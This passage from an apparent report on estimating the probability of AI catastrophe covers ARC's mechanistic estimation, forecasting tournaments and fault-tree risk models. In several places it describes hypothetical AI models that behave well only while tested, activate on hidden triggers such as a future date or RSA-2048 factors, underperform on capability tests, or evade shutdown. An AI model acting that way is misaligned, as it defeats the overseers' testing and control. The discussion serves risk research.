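The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Like the scoring rules in forecasting tournaments, the penalty rewards honest estimates whatever α is.

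| Size of the error | Cost of an underestimate relative to an overestimate, α = 1.5 | The same, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 1 | 26 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 168 |

*Calculated for a negligible ε.*

Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimation method that starts with a collection of typical activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target word. The method discards the lowest-scoring ones, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats the process until the remaining activations produce the target. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the estimated probability. If a tenth were kept in each of seven rounds, for example, the estimate would be one in 10 million.

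In tests on Wu and Hilton's models and inputs with α at 1.5, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as their extrapolation method on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the extrapolation method did best because it tended to overestimate, which this score penalizes less. Without the adjustment that had relied on the true answers, the importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest words.

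Parulekar and Liu conclude that people auditing a model for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. But someone worried about underestimates could instead use the more accurate method and add a safety margin. Choosing that margin would be difficult because both methods' errors vary greatly between target words. The typical spread ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000.

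The true probabilities are uncertain too, because an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives the measured rate a typical error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their method can reach activations that no actual text would produce, and they describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee of safety.

### Estimates without running the network

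Researchers deduce a mechanistic estimate from a network's weights, without relying on sampled runs. ARC's approach is to pass an approximate description of all the inputs through the network. In the simplest version, the description is a bell curve in many dimensions, defined by the average of each activation and how each pair of activations varies together. The algorithm calculates how the first layer's weights would change these numbers, then does the same for each following layer until it reaches the output.

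Real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks statistics called cumulants. The first two orders contain the activations' averages and pairwise relationships, and the higher orders describe departures from the bell curve. Tracking more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

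They applied this to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, whose weights they had set at random. They proved that for a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently wide network and a sufficiently small error, their best algorithm needs much less computation than sampling. If n is the number of units in each layer and ε is the typical error, then apart from constant factors:

Sampling: n² / ε² operations

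Mechanistic estimate: n / ε² operations

The proof covers a simplified class of networks, so the paper also reports experiments on more typical ones. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, its algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The algorithm's advantage was larger for rare events. It estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For probabilities around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%, while that number of sampled runs would have had only about a 1% chance of producing a single case. The algorithm outperformed every alternative tested until the probability approached one in 57 million.

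These savings are in arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's own summary of the work, reports that the algorithms often took longer than sampling in practice because the researchers hadn't optimised the software. The advantage also shrinks as networks get deeper, from a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

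A network with random weights can't do anything useful and isn't a safety concern, but every network starts with random weights. ARC therefore compares the result for random weights to the first step of a proof by induction. The remaining step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC expects that step to be possible because of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any kind of network, a mechanistic algorithm can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if it also receives an explanation of the particular network's structure. The explanation must not be much longer than the list of the network's weights.

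A mechanistic algorithm may run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that other inputs will give similar results. Suppose a network takes 100 binary digits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument suggests that it almost always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the probability of a 1 at 100%. The mechanistic algorithm would still put it at practically zero, because it counts only the 100 inputs it has checked, out of 2¹⁰⁰. It can reach 100% only if the explanation includes a reason why the network always outputs 1.

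The algorithm does not treat good behaviour on a million test inputs as evidence about other inputs until there is a reason to connect them. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only during tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that large surprises have causes. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a network will output 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and the explanation can describe it. For example, the network might ignore all but the first ten binary digits of its input. The algorithm would then need to check only their 1,024 combinations.

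The explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Only an algorithm has to read the explanation, so people don't have to understand it. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be as incomprehensible as the networks themselves. Most other interpretability research aims for a partial description that people can follow, whereas ARC wants a complete one that a computer can use. If this worked, an algorithm could predict a system's behaviour from its weights even if people could not interpret the system, which would make it inspectable in the sense that matters here.

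The source of the explanation would still matter, because ARC doesn't require the algorithm to be able to check that an explanation is true. ARC plans for a second process to build the explanation during training, perhaps using as much computation as the training. A regulator who received a finished model and an explanation from its developer would therefore have to trust the developer or supervise the training.

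The weights alone might not be enough to estimate the probability. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals no more than observing its inputs and outputs. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that analysing a network's weights could be hopeless if somebody scrambled them in this way. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording each structure as it forms during training.

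### What makes trained networks harder

As ARC admits, treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate, because training has selected its weights for a purpose. Relationships that are negligible in a random network can become the main cause of a trained network's behaviour.

A method that works one layer at a time can miss relationships between layers. Suppose a network's first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the second layer calculates the same answer again and outputs 1 if the two agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But an algorithm that has kept no record of how the first layer produced its answer will treat the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance that the output is 1.

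No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every possible network. A network could contain a logic puzzle and misbehave only when the input solves it, and it can be infeasible to find out whether a large puzzle even has a solution. ARC argues that a reasonable estimate may still be possible. If the puzzle has 100 randomly chosen conditions, and a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8, the average chance of satisfying them all across such puzzles is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000. That estimate could be badly wrong if training selected an unusually easy puzzle. The explanation behind the estimate would then have to include how training selected the puzzle.

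This makes the estimate resemble a probability from a reference class. Somebody has to describe the process that produced the network and decide which features of the result to treat as random. ARC hopes that watching the training will settle those choices, but so far it has shown this only in limited cases. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second was trained. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate.

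In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director divides the plan into two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely, and that finding such explanations is practical, which the director gives less than even odds. The director puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%. These figures are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, but the director thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

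### The detector and the inputs

Even a perfect estimate of P(C(M(x)) = 1) would measure catastrophic risk only as accurately as the detector, C, identifies catastrophes. ARC doesn't know how to build an adequate detector. Its starting idea is to have a weaker but more trustworthy AI model examine each of the stronger model's suggestions, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model.

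A detector that recognised only one catastrophe in ten would make the estimate ten times too low, which might still be good enough to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. But if the detector was a weaker model that could never recognise a certain kind of catastrophe, and the stronger model being tested could predict this, the estimate for a dangerous model could be zero. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless suggestion in a million, a safe model would have an estimated risk of one in a million. That would hide the difference between it and a dangerous model that makes one catastrophic suggestion in a trillion.

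The estimate also applies only to the inputs in D. Hilton describes a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers can't easily write convincing news from 2032, but they could randomise details such as the president's name, and a tiny share of the resulting documents might trigger the bad behaviour. If the algorithm found three neurons that each responded to one detail, and determined that all three together would trigger bad behaviour, it could detect the danger without anyone finding a document that activated them all.

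David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that reading a network's internals can supply the probability in the hardest cases. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he discusses an example, which he attributes to ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, of a model that waits to attack until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factorise. Any inputs that testers generate beforehand will have almost no chance of containing the right factors, so even a correct estimate of the probability of an attack on those inputs will be close to zero. Yet the factors may be certain to appear one day. ARC accepts that its current methods don't solve this and says it would need to understand future inputs as well as the model does.

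### Matolcsi's other objections

Matolcsi also thinks that correlations in the real world will make many estimates fail. Suppose a model misbehaves when a request is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two requests out of 10,000. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about 8 requests out of a trillion. If they always occurred together, the rate would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The weights may contain no information about which case is true, because the correlation depends on the people who write requests.

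According to Matolcsi, ARC usually answers that the algorithm needs to know only as much as the model does. A model that is planning to attack must have some expectation of when its opportunity will come, and the algorithm could use the same information. Matolcsi replies that this doesn't help with accidental misbehaviour, because a model probably has no idea how often something will trigger it. If the model is planning deliberately, he thinks the task becomes finding out what it believes, and he doesn't see how passing distributions through its layers would help. He adds that after a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain the meaning of "what the model knows".

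ARC's 2026 account partly answers the problem of correlations. Researchers can sample requests to measure how often people ask for help with homework and which properties of requests occur together. This is safer than judging a model by samples of its behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped ordinary requests that way. ARC admits that it has spent very little time on the details. Samples also can't show how often three rare properties coincide if they have never done so.

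Matolcsi's greatest doubt is whether low probabilities can be estimated at all for a realistic model. He asks how anyone could calculate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, would write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". ChatGPT could reach that ending through an enormous number of different stories.

When he wrote this, importance sampling had outperformed ARC's own method in ARC's only language model experiment. The 2026 work on random networks has since shown that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling by a wide margin, but his question remains open because it concerns a trained model and a long reply. ARC recommends his posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to its readers. Matolcsi sees promise in a less ambitious approach, training models to lower the estimates without treating the estimates as true probabilities.

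### Using a partial understanding

Interpretability research that people can follow could supply a likelihood ratio, for example by finding an internal sign of deception, even if it doesn't produce a complete probability.

As in the earlier example, suppose 930 models have passed every test and 30 of them are dangerous, so the probability of danger is 3.2% and further testing cannot lower it. A tool flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, which comes to 27 dangerous models and 45 safe ones. The probability of danger is then 37.5% for a flagged model and about 0.35% for an unflagged one. Although the tool is often wrong, it lowers the probability for unflagged models well below 3.2%.

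This works only if the 90% applies to dangerous models that pass every test, and those models may also be the hardest to detect from their internals. Researchers can measure the tool's error rates on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might show different internal signs.

Interpretability can also make ordinary tests more informative. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 while suppressing internal activity associated with recognizing tests. A model that misbehaved in 5% of runs under such conditions would have only about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 independent runs without misbehaving, even if it always passed the normal version of the test. But an assessor would need to know how often the same suppression makes a safe model misbehave before treating a failure as a sign of danger.

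## What expert forecasts and step-by-step risk models have delivered

Nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's weights. But governments and companies that want a number can get an estimate without understanding the network, either by asking people with a good forecasting record or by breaking a catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each step.

### The 2022 tournament

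From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on these dangers, and the others were superforecasters, who have an exceptional record on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants debated in teams and could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

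The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity this century and a 0.38% chance of killing everyone, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may have been about how dangerous the world is in general.

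The experts were an unusual group. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have taken the danger more seriously than those who left.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The answers in odds were about a million times lower. One reader suspected that the examples printed beside the odds, many of them very unlikely events, had more effect than the odds format itself. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. Even if the effect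 on them were a thousand times weaker, it could change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The figures of 0.1% and 25% that Lohn analysed come from this study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts suggested by effective altruists or by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

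| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

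The two groups' estimates began 250 times apart and were still about 170 times apart after eight weeks of discussion. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concludes that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups started from different comparisons, which is another example of the reference class problem. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

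The participants also looked for cruxes, which are events whose outcome by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would make them more concerned, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Yet the institute expects one of its best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

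One reason cruxes are hard to find is mathematical. An event can be expected to narrow the gap between two groups only if they disagree about how likely it is. Coherent people can't expect, on average, to change their own probabilities, so if both groups think an event is equally likely, the gap between them will on average be the same after they learn the outcome as it is now, however strongly each would react. Ana and Ben, in the earlier example, disagreed sharply about whether a cyberattack would shut down a power grid, but in the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about nearer-term events.

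### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI capabilities. Three covered scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025.

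| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups had expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they count as roughly one observation, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1, rather than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

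Outside AI, the experts didn't have the same advantage. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

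The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of catastrophe, so the results could not show, as it had hoped, whose long-range estimates deserved more trust. Neither the sceptics nor the concerned can claim that good forecasters agree with them.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress since then, too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. AI has since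 solved one. Some experts see all these misses as a single error, because AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI.

Someone who has underestimated AI progress should probably raise their estimate of the danger too, but by how much? In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios:

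| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If someone accepts the figures for 2100 and treats these as the only two scenarios, raising their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50% would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 2.8% to 6%. Becoming certain of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. If the same fivefold difference applied to the sceptics, becoming certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate from 0.12% to at most 0.6%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. The rest of the disagreement between the two groups is about what powerful AI would do and how society would respond, which none of the 38 questions tested.

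### What the current estimates are estimates of

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at above 10%, but some news coverage shortened the time frame. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quotes the estimate correctly but uses "this decade" in its summary, and The Irish Times changed the deadline to 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

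Other estimates are vague about the event they predict. *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports a warning that the researcher Nikola Jurkovic issued in November 2026. The "risk to humanity" in the headline could mean extinction or something much milder. Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable", but Harford also quotes him as saying that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

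The word "catastrophe" also covers a wide range of harm. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about a fifth of that financial threshold.

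The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI systems. It launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. Each week, several leading AI models search the web, read what they find, and submit probabilities with a short explanation (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Harford reports that the models' forecasts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives human experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for a catastrophe caused by AI.

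| Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Who estimated it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | The institute's expert panel | 62% |
| About a tenth of humanity dies | 2030 | AIRO | below 0.5% |
| About a tenth of humanity dies | 2030 | The institute's expert panel | 0.3% |
| About a tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | AIRO | below 5% |
| About a tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | The institute's expert panel | 2% |
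| Everyone dies | 2036 | Hubinger | above 10% |
| Everyone dies | 2100 | Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.38% |

When people and AI systems estimate the probability of the same event by the same date, their answers are fairly close. This may be because the AI systems can find the experts' answers online. But the superforecasters gave a lower probability for extinction by 2100 than Hubinger gives for extinction by 2036, although their deadline is 64 years later, so definitions can't explain the whole spread. The philosopher Carissa Véliz tells The Irish Times that people should treat all such predictions as guesses, though she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

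### Whether skill at ordinary questions carries over

The case for trusting AIRO is that the best AI models forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public test. According to Epoch AI, a research group, its questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. A forecaster can do well on such questions by finding out how often something has happened before and adjusting a little. That method doesn't work for extinction, and exaggerating tiny probabilities, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor, would hardly lower a forecaster's score on ForecastBench.

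AIRO also asks how the danger would change if AI progressed faster or slower. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute tested AI models on conditional questions like these about a year ago, and the models did much worse than on ordinary questions. They have probably improved since, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

Harford mentions the counter-argument that AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, such as AI killing a thousand people, and that these forecasts can be checked. If smaller disasters turn out to be more common than forecasters expected, larger ones may be too.

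How useful small disasters are for checking forecasts of large ones depends on how the two are linked. The expert panel's median estimates for 2050 were 62% for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 2% for one that kills a tenth of humanity. An expert who gives both estimates implies that the chance of the catastrophe is about 3% if a smaller event happens, and the coming years will not test that figure as they will the 62%.

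Suppose researchers observed enough small disasters to find that events ten times deadlier are three to five times rarer. Seven tenfold steps separate 50 deaths from 500 million, so the largest events would be about 2,200 to 78,000 times rarer than the smallest (3⁷ to 5⁷). That range is wide, but much more useful than having no estimate. However, it applies only if large disasters have the same causes as small ones. The panel most often expected smaller events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. If extinction would require AI systems to deliberately take control from humans, counting power cuts caused by faulty software would do little to help estimate its probability.

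### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

An analyst can ask what would have to happen before a disaster, rather than asking for its probability directly. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* does this with a single step. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached certain milestones, such as matching expert teams at solving problems in a virology laboratory. Testers can check whether AI has reached a milestone, but the size of the increase in risk is still expert opinion.

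Engineers use longer chains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors. The study's main tool was the fault tree, in which the analyst starts with a disaster, lists the failures that could cause it, and connects them with AND and OR. An event tree works in the opposite direction, from a first failure to its possible consequences.

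Suppose a reactor overheats if its main pump AND its backup pump fail, OR if a pipe breaks. In a given year, each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the pipe a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking. If the failures are independent, the probability of overheating is about:

(1/100 × 1/100) + 1/100,000 = 11 in 100,000

Analysts can calculate the probability of a reactor overheating from pump and pipe failures, without having seen a reactor overheat. But the result depends on their list of what can go wrong. If the list omits a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that would stop both pumps, the actual probability is about ten times higher than the calculated one.

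Bayesian networks deal with the problem of shared causes. They represent each factor as a point in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for every combination of causes. Suppose an attack has six steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. Each step succeeds 80% of the time with a good system and 20% of the time with a bad one, so each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying six chances of 50% gives 1.6%. The right answer is:

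½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ = 13.1%

Treating the steps as independent would make the attack look one-eighth as likely as it is. Most current models of AI risk make this assumption, according to Jackson and colleagues, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to decide when AI has made cybercrime intolerably dangerous. They apply the idea to phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing, more personal and more numerous, but it can also help to detect them. A network can combine all these effects, but the number of probabilities needed for a factor doubles with each yes-or-no cause added, from eight with three causes to 1,024 with ten. Standard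 networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out one of the most detailed methods so far. They choose a type of attacker, target and attack. They estimate the yearly damage without AI by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They find the chance of success by dividing the attack into stages and estimating the chance of succeeding at each one. Finally, they estimate how much AI would change each of these numbers.

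Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year. An attack has five stages, each with a 60% chance of working, so about 8% of attacks succeed. If each success costs $2 million, the expected damage is about $31 million a year. Now suppose AI lets each group attack twice as many companies and raises the chance at each stage to 70%. The damage rises to about $134 million. These numbers are invented, but the inputs to a real model come from similar places:

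| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attackers, attempts and damage without AI | Records of past attacks, with experts filling the gaps |
| Chance of success at each stage without AI | Mostly experts |
| The AI model's score on standard hacking tests | Measurement |
| How much that score raises each of the other numbers | Experts, or AI models imitating them |

Experts give a range for each input as well as a best guess. A computer then picks a value from every range at random, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. This gives estimates such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, AI increased the risk across different types of attack in the full cyber models. In some cases it made attackers more capable, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people join in.

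The AI system enters the calculation in the last two rows of the table. Testers can measure that it solves, say, 60% of a set of hacking exercises, but someone then has to judge how much it would help a criminal break into a company that is defending itself. If the experts in the example had said 80% for each stage instead of 70%, the estimated damage would have been $262 million instead of $134 million, and nothing in the risk model would have shown which was right. The measured score may also be too low if the AI system recognised the test and performed below its ability.

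The gap is much wider for an AI system that escapes human control. In a cyberattack, the motive comes from criminals, whom researchers have long studied. Loss of control starts with the system itself trying to do something its developers don't want. Hacking scores don't measure the probability of this, and passing safety tests can lower it only so far, because a deceptive system could also pass. An expert would have to estimate it from their own prior, and the model would then multiply that estimate by the probability of each later step. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the final result would be too, even in a fault tree with 50 other carefully measured parts.

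Breaking the problem into steps at least shows which steps rest on judgement. Two people who put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% can find out whether they disagree about the system's motives, its abilities or people's response. Models of cyber risk can also be tested. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and damage did not rise, its makers would know something was wrong.

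### Disasters nobody has imagined

A fault tree can only include failures that somebody has listed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only past events will miss everything in the other two groups. Carpenter and colleagues want to move as many disasters as possible from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

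They take an American programme for terrorism insurance as their template. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack had happened, but this much detail let insurers look up which of the affected buildings they covered.

For AI, one team would write scenarios with a similar level of detail, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. The formula for the total loss over a period is simple:

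Total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The expected total loss from disasters is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose past kinds of AI accident cost $2 billion a year on average, and insurers think a new kind of disaster, which would cost $500 billion, has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year. That adds $5 billion a year, for a total of $7 billion. An estimate based only on past events would have been less than a third of that total.

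Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to calm some fears too, because a vague danger may look less likely once somebody has to explain how it would happen. But people often find a vivid story more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. It should help to have some people write the scenarios and others estimate their probabilities.

Each danger that writers identify shrinks the catch-all hypothesis, which covers the dangers nobody has identified, but doesn't show how much of it is left. If every new team of writers found dangers that earlier teams had missed, that would suggest that many remained. If new teams stopped finding any, there might be none left, or people might have failed to imagine the rest. The insurers have the same difficulty as every other forecaster in this section. They can calculate the cost of contaminated buildings from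 experience, but they can't calculate how often an AI system would do something that none has done before.

### What remains unsolved

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risk. They consider validation among the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the disasters that AI risk models are meant to prevent haven't happened, and there are few documented near misses. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, the records usually don't show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to establish what attacks would look like without it.

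Because no model covers every way AI could cause harm, participants thought that many current methods give only a lower limit on the risk. A lower limit can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe. A risk model's total therefore isn't comparable to a forecaster's P(doom), which is supposed to include every way a catastrophe could happen.

Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers use AI models to imitate them. Studies have found that the models' answers are often similar to those of human experts. This similarity is reassuring only if the humans are right, which nobody can check for catastrophes. The workshop report also warns of circularity, because the models producing the estimates are similar to the ones being assessed. A model that could recognise a safety test might also recognise a question about how dangerous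 it was.

The participants suggested some partial checks. Analysts can vary one input at a time to see how much each affects the result. If changing an expert's guess from 10% to 50% hardly affects it, there is no need to settle on a more exact figure. Analysts can also build several models on different assumptions and compare them, as climate scientists do. However, models that rely on the same experts and tests could all agree and still be wrong.

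Jackson and colleagues think agreement about what to do may matter more than agreement about total damage. The estimate of yearly damage from AI-enabled attacks might be $1 billion in one risk model and $20 billion in another, while in both, restricting access to an AI model would prevent more damage than training companies' staff. A government choosing between the two measures wouldn't need to know which total was right, unless restricting access was so expensive that it would be worthwhile only if the damage was closer to $20 billion.

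## How to decide under each view

A government that has to choose between safeguards can't wait for agreement about whether probabilities of catastrophe are justified. Suppose a safeguard costs 1% of everything at stake and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that destroys all of it. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard, the safeguard lowers the expected loss when:

p/2 > 1%, so p > 2%

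The threshold depends on the safeguard as well as the danger. If the same money removed only a tenth of the risk, p would have to be above 10%.

### Comparing one number with 2%

A Bayesian needs to know only which side of 2% the probability is on. They would adopt the safeguard at Irving's 50% or Hubinger's 10%, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone who can't decide between 5% and 40% doesn't need to narrow the estimate, because every number in that range leads to the same decision.

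The decision is harder for someone who doesn't know whether to believe the sceptics' 0.1% or the concerned group's 25% from the 2023 study. If they average the two numbers by how much they trust each, the result exceeds the 2% needed to justify the safeguard as long as the concerned group gets at least about 8% of the weight. With equal weights, the average is 12.6%. But logarithmic pooling, which Lohn suggests for experts who judge the same evidence, gives 1.8% with equal weights, which is too low to justify the safeguard. A Bayesian can always reach a decision, but here it depends on how they combine the experts' estimates.

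### Rules for deciding with a range

Someone who keeps the whole range of probabilities from 0.1% to 25% cannot decide by expected value alone, because the safeguard loses almost 1% of what is at stake at the low end and gains 11.5% at the high end. They need a further rule. The possible rules are easier to tell apart if there is also a compromise option, which gives up 0.6% of what is at stake and removes a quarter of the risk.

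| Option | Expected loss if p is 0.1% | If p is 2% | If p is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1% | 2% | 25% |
| Compromise | 0.68% | 2.1% | 19.4% |
| Full safeguard | 1.05% | 2% | 13.5% |

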